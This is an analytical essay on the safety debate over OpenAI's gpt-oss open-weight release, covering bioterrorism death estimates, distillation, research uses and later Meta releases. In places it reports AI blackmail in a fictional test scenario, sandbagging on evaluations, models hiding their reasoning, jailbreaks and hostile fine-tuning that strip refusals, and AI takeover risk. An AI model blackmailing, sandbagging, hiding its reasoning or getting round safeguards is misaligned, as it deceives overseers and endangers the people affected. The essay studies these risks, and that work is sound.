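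By April 2026, closed models had far surpassed the level OpenAI used for comparison in 2025. SecureBio found that pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its standard knowledge tests. That result is not direct evidence about open models, but by one recent estimate they trail closed ones by about three months on average.

This also complicates proposals that tie safety requirements to a model's distance from the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter evaluation for open models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier rises, a model that would have caused alarm a year earlier could qualify for lighter evaluation. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. A developer could then truthfully say that its High model did not significantly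 advance the frontier, because someone else had already published one.

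## Estimates of the release's total harm and benefit

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Altman wrote that the company expected "far more good than bad" to come from it. He mentioned privacy, new research and help with health questions, but gave no figures. Greenblatt tentatively supported the release even though he expected it to cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism. Mowshowitz thought it was a huge mistake even without counting direct misuse. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz were both mostly concerned with how the release would affect the later development of much more powerful AI systems.

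### The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt had worked out most of his position before gpt-oss came out. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, published in June 2025, Greenblatt (2025) considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, was this capable. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would, and asked how bad it would be if some of these models had open weights.

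Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 deaths a year "in expectation". Expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000. Most of his estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

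These figures are not quite consistent. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an extra chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic that killed 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the possible harm is "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare and extreme events account for much of the expected total, and that one attack might inspire others. He may have included outcomes worse than COVID-19, but he does not give the average death toll he assumed. The estimate is best read as tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand deaths a year, and he calls it quite uncertain.

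A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* compared Greenblatt's estimate with the historical record. The commenter calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. In today's population of 8.23 billion, that would be about 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's 100,000 would be an increase of roughly 4%. The commenter did not know whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, which he thought were not yet public. He also understood his estimate to be similar to those of relevant experts, but readers could not check this.

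Greenblatt's figure also depends on comparing open models with a world that has no open-weight models at this level and whose closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Safeguards in mid-2025 were weaker than that, and he pointed out that companies had deployed o3 and the other models he had doubts about without high-quality ones. If an attacker can get the same help from a closed model, an open one adds fewer deaths than his estimate suggests.

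Greenblatt thought most of the risk at this level of capability could disappear if DNA synthesis companies screened orders and customers much more strictly. Removing virology texts from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He wanted any company that publishes such a model to at least filter the data this way and argue publicly for better DNA screening.

### From 100,000 a year to 2,000 for gpt-oss

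In August, Greenblatt put the deaths from the gpt-oss release at "maybe ~2000". *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* does not show how he reached this number or whether it covers one year or the model's whole period of use. He describes it as counterfactual, meaning it counts only deaths that would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the weights private. He adds that the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if other developers were always at least as careful.

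Greenblatt could have started from his 25% chance that gpt-oss met the High threshold. If only models above that threshold added deaths, a 25% chance of 100,000 deaths a year would give an expected 25,000. Reaching his figure of 2,000 would then require assuming that about 92% of those deaths would have happened anyway, because attackers could have used another open model. This is plausible, since comparable Chinese models were already available. But he may have reasoned differently, for example by counting some deaths from a model below the threshold.

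The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about other models. If gpt-oss were responsible for 20% of the 25,000 deaths rather than 8%, the estimate would be 5,000. At 1%, it would be 250. OpenAI's tests cannot settle which share is correct because they only compare the models' scores. How many attackers would choose gpt-oss over Kimi K2 or Qwen also depends on other things, such as how easy each model is to run.

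Some users reported that the model was weak outside benchmarks. That weakness could reduce the estimate further, though Greenblatt did not offer a revised number. The estimate covers only bioterrorism, so it leaves out any cybercrime or fraud that the model makes easier.

### Why Greenblatt thought the benefits could be larger

In his June post, Greenblatt first asked whether ordinary benefits could justify 100,000 deaths a year. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, after allowing for the wider economic damage of pandemics, so the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with keeping the same models closed. He doubted that the economic benefits were that large, and concluded that releasing such models would be harmful overall if it did nothing about bigger risks.

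The same values give a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion for 2,000 deaths. Mowshowitz cites research estimating that AI tools produced $97 billion in consumer surplus (the value to users beyond what they paid) in 2024, though he thought such estimates could be inflated. The ordinary benefits of gpt-oss would have to equal 2% to 21% of that $97 billion to cover the cost. Even 2% would be hard for one release to reach, because only benefits that users could not get from another model should count, just as Greenblatt counts only the deaths that other models would not have caused.

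Greenblatt's support therefore rests on loss of control, a future in which powerful AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct them. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. He gave two main reasons why open-weight models could reduce this danger:

- Researchers outside the AI companies can do safety work that requires the weights.
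- More people see what AI can do and take its risks seriously. Greenblatt thought this would also help against other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

Because the potential loss is so large, even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism. The table shows the reduction needed to break even, using the commenter's figure for world population. Greenblatt did not publish this calculation, and the second and third rows use more optimistic assumptions about AI than his.

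| Expected share of humanity killed | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths | Reduction needed to offset 2,000 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.65 billion | 1 part in 16,500 | 1 part in 823,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | 1 part in 823 | 1 part in 41,000 |
| 0.01% | 823,000 | 1 part in 8 | 1 part in 412 |

The first row shows how someone can expect a release to kill thousands of people and still support it. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.01% of humanity, or about 800,000 people, open models would have to reduce that danger by an eighth to justify 100,000 deaths from the release, and it is hard to believe they would reduce it that much.

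Conversely, if releasing gpt-oss raised the risk from later AI by one part in 823,000, the expected harm would double, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models could increase the danger by helping outside researchers build more capable systems. More speculatively, they might slow progress by taking revenue from the largest companies. He thought the overall effect was probably good but did not fully justify this, because it depends on difficult questions about the value of a little more safety research and public awareness.

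He concluded that releasing models at this level was "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He considered it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to release a model with a reasonable chance of being at that level, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

He also thought open weights would probably become harmful on balance once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that could help develop new biological weapons, but thought releasing their weights would probably be harmful too. He would support open weights less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models, because the main benefit could then come without a public release.

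### Whether terrorists and researchers would use the models

Readers challenged both the harms and the benefits in Greenblatt's argument. One cited a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked how terrorists could do great damage with few resources. Entrants suggested many attacks that needed no biological weapon, yet real terrorists do not seem to maximise damage in this way. The reader argued that if hardly anyone wants to kill as many people as possible, better instructions will cause few extra deaths.

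Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk, but said his estimate already accounted for it. He argued that adding a few tenths of a percentage point to the annual risk would take only a small number of slightly competent attempts. He also worried that an early, heavily publicized incident could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States. Past terrorism would then be weaker evidence of the risk. Another reader thought his 0.1% figure was too low.

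A second objection was that safety researchers had little use for large open models. One reader had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the strongest open models of early 2025, and found little. Researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding large ones. The reader added that removing biology from the training data would hurt sales less for a small model, because customers who need broad knowledge tend to choose large ones.

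Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger models as the software improved. But he thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter for safety research.

This objection applies less strongly to gpt-oss than to DeepSeek's models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs several data-centre processors, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one and the 20b version runs on a good home computer. The 20b version is close to what the reader recommended, a small model that researchers can afford to use. Mowshowitz had also hoped for small models, ideally small enough for a phone, because he thought they would carry less risk. If most researchers chose the 20b version, the research benefit would be an argument for publishing that model but not the larger one.

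Another reader worried that open weights could lead directly to loss of control. A dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests (sandbagging), and the developer might then publish it by mistake. Copies could spread, and no one would be able to shut them all down. Greenblatt assumes that companies will mostly recognise models that are too dangerous to publish, although he accepts that they could underestimate one. There is little reason to suspect gpt-oss of sandbagging, because users criticised it for doing better on benchmarks than in practice.

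### Mowshowitz's objection about helping competitors

Mowshowitz considered direct misuse a real risk, but he expected the main practical downside to come from distillation, in which a developer gives one model a large number of problems, keeps its good answers, and trains another model to reproduce them. Reasoning models are particularly useful for this because the second model can also learn the steps that lead to the answer.

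gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, unlike OpenAI's closed models, and it is cheap to run, so Mowshowitz thought that the cost of very good training data had "just plummeted". As Interconnects pointed out on release day, the Apache 2.0 licence leaves the models available for distillation. Other developers could also build directly on the weights, and OpenAI had published a guide to fine-tuning them. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to do all of this and to work out much of how OpenAI had trained the models. The gap between American and Chinese AI would then narrow, and people would cite the result as proof that American restrictions on chip exports had failed.

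Helping competitors could affect safety indirectly by adding to the pressure to move quickly, because a leading developer with a short lead has less time for precautions before a competitor catches up. Mowshowitz also warned that anyone building on gpt-oss could train its reasoning directly, which OpenAI had avoided, to get better benchmark scores, and that the new model might then learn to hide what it was doing.

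Greenblatt had allowed for this objection in June, when he wrote that releasing weights is bad if it reveals substantial new methods that other leading developers do not already know. He did not consider it decisive then, because most AI companies were already "very leaky". The two writers therefore disagree partly about how much OpenAI's competitors learned from gpt-oss.

### Why Chinese developers might not need gpt-oss

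The long comment on Mowshowitz's coverage came from someone who had found gpt-oss unreliable and ignorant, and who doubted that Chinese developers would want its outputs. Alibaba's Qwen team already had an open model that matched gpt-oss-120b on the benchmarks where it did well and was much better at everything else. That model had about twice as many total parameters and four times as many active ones, but this would matter little to a company that trains large models. Qwen's developers also had their own well-tested methods for distillation and reinforcement learning. gpt-oss could produce training data faster, but that wouldn't help if the data weren't good enough to use. The commenter thought the same was true of DeepSeek and others.

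The Artificial Analysis ranking quoted by Willison supports this reply, since it put DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B ahead of gpt-oss-120b. The developers of those two models would gain little from training them to imitate gpt-oss in general, but could still benefit from imitating it on a task it does better. Mowshowitz reported that gpt-oss set a new best result for open models on REFUTE, which tests how well models check whether code is correct. He also quoted a programmer who found it clearly smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3 in his own early tests.

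The design seems to have offered little to copy. One researcher called gpt-oss "probably the most standard" mixture-of-experts model ever made. The researcher noted that the efficiency techniques in the model card were already public, and that developers had begun adding the newest of them to common software before the release. The weights may reveal more about OpenAI's training than the design does, but that information is difficult to extract.

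Mowshowitz had also published answers from two chatbots, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.1, about the release's likely effects. o3-pro predicted a large boost for China, but the commenter found serious mistakes in its answer. For example, it gave Chinese developers a 55% chance of matching GPT-4 by the end of 2026, which they had already done in 2024. Mowshowitz replied that he had noticed most of the errors and had concluded from the answers only that gpt-oss would matter if it was a real improvement.

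He later made a much weaker claim than his original prediction of a rush to copy gpt-oss. In Mowshowitz (2025), *AI 129 comically unconstitutional*, he wrote that if the model was not good enough for distillation or any other use, "it won't matter at all". He still worried that it might solve one particular problem and that developers could then teach the solution to other models, even if few people wanted to use gpt-oss. This worry is compatible with the commenter's low opinion of the model.

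Competitors can distil closed models too. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who considers distillation nearly impossible to stop because it only requires sending questions to a model. If he is right, a Chinese company that wanted to learn from OpenAI could use its stronger closed models, though usually without seeing their full reasoning. DeepSeek R1 already provided full reasoning, so gpt-oss was not the only source of it. These alternatives make the distillation objection considerably weaker than Mowshowitz first suggested.

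Chinese open models later overtook gpt-oss, but this does not show who was right, because Mowshowitz and the commenter would both have expected it. The commenter thought Chinese developers could already make better models without gpt-oss. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it had used gpt-oss as a teacher model, or a new model that shared gpt-oss's unusual behavior.

### What outside researchers did with the weights

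Greenblatt expected the release to help his employer, Redwood Research, and other organisations in a similar position. The first studies appeared within weeks. Some examined gpt-oss itself, while others used it to repeat earlier safety experiments.

*GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model* (Guive, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce results from Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" report, which tested whether models would take harmful actions such as blackmail in fictional workplaces. In the scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI whose main goal is to serve American interests. Alex reads company emails and learns that a new executive, Kyle, wants to replace it with a more cosmopolitan AI. The emails also reveal that Kyle is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him.

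The title is Guive's opinion of the result. A commenter compared gpt-oss's confusion with that of o3 and o4-mini, which had often misunderstood the situation and played a different character in Anthropic's original study. Anthropic's researchers had reduced the problem by changing the set-up, and the commenter thought the same changes might work for gpt-oss. If OpenAI's training causes this confusion, outsiders could use gpt-oss to investigate a problem it shares with closed models. But a test cannot show whether a model would blackmail anyone if the model does not understand the scenario. An earlier critic had also said the scenario pushed models too obviously towards blackmail.

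Another early analysis looked for traces of OpenAI's training in the list of numbers that gpt-oss stores for each token. The tokens that stood out were either very common or typical of reasoning, especially about code. This might mean that OpenAI ended training with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, or that training affects reasoning words more strongly throughout. In the discussion afterward, Finke argued that OpenAI could improve its data filtering, because the model had learned pieces of internet text that the company would presumably have wanted to remove.

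This was the kind of study of OpenAI's methods that Mowshowitz feared, and it also gave outsiders some evidence about a safety measure that OpenAI had described only briefly. Its guesses about the order of training and the quality of a filter would not be enough for a competitor to repeat OpenAI's work.

A participant in the same discussion was preparing an experiment that would stop gpt-oss from using certain reasoning words and measure how much worse it performed. Such experiments can help show whether a model relies on its written steps to reach its answer, which matters to anyone who hopes to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. gpt-oss is a suitable subject because OpenAI did not directly train its reasoning to look good. Versions that other people have trained further may have lost this property, so researchers need to start from the original weights.

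Running the model at home also helped to explain some strange behaviour on Amazon's cloud service. A user there had seen gpt-oss act as if someone had told it to ignore its rules, and suspected Amazon of inserting hidden instructions. According to a comment on *AI 129 comically unconstitutional*, the likelier cause was that Amazon had given the model no instructions at all. In that situation, gpt-oss sometimes invents its own instructions and follows them, occasionally taking on a bizarre personality. The commenter could reproduce this reliably with the 20b version on a laptop. With a closed model, an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether such behaviour came from the model or from the company's hidden instructions.

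Mowshowitz also mentions an analysis of 10 million outputs from gpt-oss-20b and experiments on whether the model had memorised its training data. Jack Morris said he had reversed part of OpenAI's training to recover something like a base model, which he then published. If it behaves like a real base model, it would partly meet Lambert's complaint that OpenAI had not released one. OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest for finding flaws in the 20b model. Mowshowitz was pleased that the company was holding the contest at all but thought it should have done so before publishing the weights, when it could still have fixed any flaws people found.

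These examples support Greenblatt's claim that outsiders can learn things from open weights that they could not easily learn through a company's interface. They are much weaker evidence that such work reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Most concern the peculiarities of one model, and several used the smaller version.

### What misuse could reveal about the estimate

Within days of the release, a user publicly shared a way to make gpt-oss comply with requests it was meant to refuse. OpenAI had assumed that attackers would get past the refusals, so this alone does not make the harm greater than the company expected.

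The absence of a catastrophe would be very weak evidence about whether Greenblatt's estimate was right. If all of his 2,000 expected deaths came from a pandemic that killed 30 million people, the release would have about a one-in-15,000 chance of causing it. Even his figure of 100,000 deaths a year from all such open models would mean one pandemic of that size every 300 years on average, so in either case there would most likely be no deaths in any given year.

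Smaller events, such as failed attacks in which someone had relied on an open model, would be more informative. They would give a better idea of how many people attempt attacks and how much the model helps them. They would also test Greenblatt's concern that widely reported early incidents could inspire more attacks.

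## What the release did to the case against safety-minded labs publishing weights

The case against a safety-minded laboratory publishing its weights rests on four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards.
3. The developer cannot know in advance the worst that people will be able to do with the model.
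4. When a careful laboratory publishes weights, it makes releases by less careful developers look respectable.

The first three apply to any developer, and only the fourth gives careful labs a special reason to hold back. Much depends on the third, because if a developer could show that even a hostile expert would get little dangerous help from a model, it would hardly matter that the release was permanent or that people could remove the refusals.

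### Opposition to every release, or only above some limit

Taken without qualification, these premises imply that a careful lab should never publish the weights of a capable language model. The best-known critics of gpt-oss did not go that far. Manheim objected specifically to publishing frontier models. Mowshowitz called the release a huge mistake, but he had hoped for a model small enough to run on a phone and was glad that OpenAI stopped at 120 billion parameters. Greenblatt opposed publication only above certain levels of capability.

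Safety researchers had often left it unclear which models they meant. In an online discussion a few months after Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, one participant said nobody serious thought existing models created a significant biological risk. Another replied that a researcher who had just co-written a paper on open models and pandemics was claiming that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. This second participant thought safety researchers broadly agreed that publishing some future frontier systems might be unacceptable but agreed on little about which ones, and that this uncertainty was much of what worried supporters of open weights. A third answered that if nobody knows which future systems are safe to publish, researchers should find out before anyone does something irreversible.

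By the summer of 2025, some policy researchers were rejecting the choice between open and closed altogether. Six days before gpt-oss came out, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy organisation, proposed a tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Developers would publish a model only when credible evidence shows they can mitigate its risks. The paper pointed out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single policy for "open-weight AI" would cover models with very different risks.

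Even people who state the first two premises strongly tend not to say that developers should never publish weights. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a later explainer for people in policy, describes the safeguards on current open models as trivially easy to get around, but it ends with a call for serious discussion of the conditions under which developers should publish increasingly capable models. Since few people wanted a total ban, the release of gpt-oss mattered less to the case for one than to the argument over where the limit should be and whether a developer can tell which side of it a model is on.

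### How OpenAI's study affected the first three premises

The study did not weaken the first premise, since no test can make a release reversible. Licence terms offer little protection after release. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models had been used for military purposes in China, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

The release strengthened the second premise, because OpenAI's researchers had reduced refusals to nearly zero. Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and warn that standard evaluations often miss such changes.

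Some researchers hope to make a model's good behaviour harder to remove by building it in from the start. In work that the explainer describes, they added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which a model first learns, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted through the usual later training, and adding the documents during only the last 10% of the initial training gave most of the benefit. This is encouraging, but ordinary later training is a much gentler test than an attacker rewarding the model for doing harm. The work also concerns how an AI system itself behaves, not whether it will answer a person's questions about viruses.

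OpenAI's study was most important for the third premise. It estimated the worst case for gpt-oss using better training software than most attackers would have. Anyone who still relies on the third premise has to argue that a real attacker could do considerably better than OpenAI did.

When Wallace and colleagues estimated the risks of gpt-oss, their cybersecurity training data had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real-world zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. They also accept that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. They used the methods of summer 2025, and copies of the model will still be around when attackers have better methods.

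The premise therefore still holds in a weaker form. A developer cannot find the exact worst case, but it can test whether a serious, well-funded attempt comes close to a dangerous level. The developer must separately judge how far short the attempt should fall, and the first premise is a reason to want a wide margin. OpenAI's evidence showed a comfortable margin in cybersecurity and a narrower one in biology.

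### The rule for release and Mowshowitz's proviso

OpenAI's decision implies that a developer may publish a model's weights only if, after hostile fine-tuning, the model stays below an absolute capability limit and adds little to what people can already do with open models.

Mowshowitz worried about the ratchet, but he accepted the comparison with other models because he thought that matching a danger somebody else has already created does not make things much worse. He approved of the rule only "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". A safety report is still useful when a company would have published the weights whatever the result, but in that case the company is not following a rule.

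The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release. Its Preparedness Framework would have made it very hard to publish a model rated High, and in July 2025 Altman delayed the release to run more safety tests. But he had announced the model in March, more than four months before its release, and had promised that people would be able to download it. Cancelling would have been embarrassing and expensive.

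A company could satisfy the proviso more convincingly by publishing its limit beforehand and saying what it will do if a model exceeds it. OpenAI did not publish its limit beforehand. The best evidence would be a developer planning to publish a model, getting a bad result and keeping the weights private.

### A standard, a concession or an easy case

Wallace and colleagues presented their study as guidance for other groups that want to publish weights, and the praise from Adler and Manheim is consistent with that. On this view, OpenAI showed that a company can publish weights and still take the worst case seriously, so other developers no longer have an excuse for testing only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests.

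Mowshowitz, who also praised the testing, wrote that OpenAI released the models because it had "caved under various pressures". Some of these came from Twitter, and some from people in high places who said that America had to lead in open models. In his account, OpenAI ended up feeling like "the bad guys for the wrong reasons". Open models did have political support at the time. Days before the release, Özcan and colleagues noted that a senior White House adviser on AI had publicly backed American leadership in this area.

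The two readings are compatible. Pressure could explain why OpenAI wanted to publish something, while its safety rules limited what it could publish. But if Mowshowitz is right about the pressure, the proviso matters more, because the same pressure could return when a model's results are closer to the limit.

Other people thought the model was too weak for its release to settle anything. Mowshowitz quotes some disappointed users who tried to explain why it knew so little. One accused OpenAI of stripping out general knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition. Others suspected the company had trained it mostly on synthetic text, perhaps to avoid copyright trouble. These are guesses, but they all suggest that OpenAI passed its own test partly by publishing a narrow model.

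That would not be a fault in the rule, which is meant to let through models that cannot do much harm. gpt-oss was not harmless in every respect, since it was better than the other open models at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But almost everyone who would set a limit on which models can be released would allow a sufficiently weak one. We therefore learn little from this release about how a company would behave in a harder case, where the model is broadly useful, commercially attractive to publish, and close enough to the limit that its test results are open to dispute.

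### Greenblatt's advice not to campaign against releases at this level

Greenblatt thought the benefits of open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons probably outweigh the deaths they would cause. So in June 2025, before gpt-oss came out, he advised people mainly worried about loss of control not to campaign against such models. By campaigning he meant things like writing op-eds, lobbying policymakers, organising employees at AI companies or running a social media campaign, but not merely saying that a release is bad.

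His first reason was that such a campaign would probably work against the campaigners' main goal, if he is right that open models help safety research and public awareness. He also thought it would hurt safety advocates politically, because open-weight models are popular with several important groups, "at least at a vibes level", and the campaign would antagonize people whose support the advocates may need later.

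Some people favour opposing early releases, even fairly harmless ones, to set a precedent before more dangerous models arrive. This argument is close to the fourth premise, and it did not persuade Greenblatt. He thought campaigners would have to fight hard for a demand they did not much believe in, and that the resulting precedent would be of doubtful value. He was not sure that campaigning against open weights would be productive at any level of capability.

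He also expected the problem to partly solve itself, because he thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to keep publishing weights once models became much more dangerous. But a company could have a commercial reason to give away even a very capable model, such as increasing demand for something else it sells.

Greenblatt still did not intend to campaign for open weights, given the number of deaths he expected. He wanted safety advocates to press companies to test their models properly, keep their existing commitments and be honest about the dangers. He thought it was good to hold a company to a promise not to publish a model at this level. He could accept a company weakening such a promise if it made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides, but he did not expect any company to do that.

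He would object to publishing more capable models, such as those that can substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves, though where he would draw the line depends on the circumstances. If researchers had basically solved misalignment, he might come to favour publishing highly capable models, but he would then worry about models that could do all biological research on their own and so spread extremely lethal weapons.

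One reader replied that it is valuable for some people to call these releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility after something goes wrong. This is consistent with Greenblatt's definition, because he did not object to people stating their view or making predictions.

Mowshowitz's account of the release suggests a more serious problem with Greenblatt's advice. If public and political pressure pushed OpenAI into publishing, opposing pressure might have had an effect too, and safety advocates who stay quiet leave only the people who want more releases to apply pressure. Greenblatt would presumably reply that there was little to gain from stopping a release at this level. His advice therefore depends on his estimate of the benefits, and people who think open models add little to safety research have much less reason to follow it.

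### Whether other developers copied the testing

The fourth premise is about other developers, so the best evidence is what they have done since August 2025. Critics feared they would copy OpenAI's decision to publish, while OpenAI's researchers hoped they would copy its hostile fine-tuning.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. One company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published an equally dangerous one with minimal evaluation. Meta published its most advanced models in early 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require one.

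OpenAI soon published two more open models, the gpt-oss-safeguard variants. According to Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, these are meant to classify content as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI recommends the original models for chat. Attackers could already retrain the original gpt-oss, so OpenAI's earlier study probably covers most of what they could achieve by retraining the variants, unless the additional training gave the variants new dangerous skills.

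OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several smaller GPT-6 models, but no larger successor to gpt-oss or any other new open-weight language model.

Meta is a more informative case because it published weights both before and after gpt-oss. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the same permissive licence as gpt-oss. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity and loss of control, and rates chemical and biological risk as moderate at most. That is more than Meta disclosed about its models of early 2025. But the rating is useful for judging an open model only if it applies to a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and the rating alone does not show whether it does.

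On 15 October Meta published a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights raise considerations of their own and says the company gave the model additional safety training for that reason. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the thresholds for release in Meta's framework. The announcement does not mention testing the model by retraining it as an attacker would. Meta may still have done so, since the announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

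Additional safety training is a weak answer to the worry about open weights, because OpenAI had removed that kind of safeguard from gpt-oss. Meta also made further training easy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the release's software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Customers need both to adapt the model to their work, but attackers can use either to remove refusals. According to Meta, the model also runs on two Apple desktop computers, so people can use it without a hosting company seeing their requests.

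Evidence from other developers is thinner. The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters and competes with the leading Chinese open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had found that Mistral's published safety framework covered only the moderation of users' inputs and did not include further capability testing. But Mistral had reportedly committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release because they cannot monitor misuse afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not present evaluations comparable to OpenAI's, and they were under little legal pressure to do so. As of July 2025, China's rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content control, intellectual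 property and users' rights.

So no other leading developer has clearly adopted OpenAI's test yet. The resources required may be part of the reason, since even Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to put every rival model through the same process. But a smaller company would have to test only its own model. It could start with anti-refusal training, which unpaid hobbyists online already do in a similar form and which takes much less specialist knowledge than the biology training.

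The critics' fear that OpenAI would make publishing weights respectable has not clearly come true either. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies were already publishing weights, so they did not need its example. Companies that had previously refused would be a better test, and Anthropic, the most prominent of these, has continued to offer its Claude models only through its own and its partners' services. OpenAI's example may still have influenced governments or public opinion, but that would be much harder to trace.

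Meta's fuller disclosure in 2026 may be partly due to OpenAI, but European law is another possible cause. According to TechCentral.ie, the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they create systemic risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for violations. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but the law still applies to the company.

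### Whether the rule can survive small models reaching High

Meta now has a loose policy on which models to publish. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Shortly before Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private.

Meta's test results would have justified that decision. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. A company following OpenAI's rule would also have kept such a model closed, so this comes close to the evidence that Mowshowitz's proviso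 requires. It falls short because Meta has not said it ever planned to publish the weights, and Meta has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed.

Wang's policy also differs from OpenAI's rule because OpenAI's limit is a fixed level of capability, at least on paper, while "our most advanced technology" changes with every new model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* described how the company secured the weights of the original, closed version of Muse Spark. Later that year, with Muse Wonder available, Meta published the weights of a newer Muse Spark. If companies always publish only the model just behind their best, open models will eventually pass any fixed limit.

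Still, Greenblatt's expectation that companies would become reluctant to publish their most capable models has held up fairly well so far, even at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, whereas Mowshowitz considered help to Chinese competitors the main practical drawback of gpt-oss.

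OpenAI's rule has its own problem if Wallace and colleagues are right that even small open models may reach High. New models would then easily pass the comparison with existing ones, but the absolute limit would rule out every model at that level. A careful laboratory could still publish weaker models, but few people would choose them, so the companies that test most carefully would have the least influence on what people download.

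A company could avoid this result by applying the limit to a model with its safeguards on, as Meta did when it rated the remaining risk of Muse Wonder. This makes sense for a hosted model because the company controls the safeguards. It would make the limit nearly meaningless for an open model, because a High model could pass by refusing the test questions, and users could then remove the refusals.

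Wallace and colleagues think safe releases will need new methods, and they suggest two. Researchers could find ways to stop users from training a model towards particular tasks. If these worked against a serious attacker, the retrained model would score lower and could pass OpenAI's existing rule. Society could also build better defences against biological and digital attacks, so that the same model would do less harm. These defences would not change the model's score, because OpenAI's rule measures what a model can do. OpenAI would have to rewrite the rule to account for them, and explain publicly how much protection was enough to justify publishing a model it had previously considered too dangerous.
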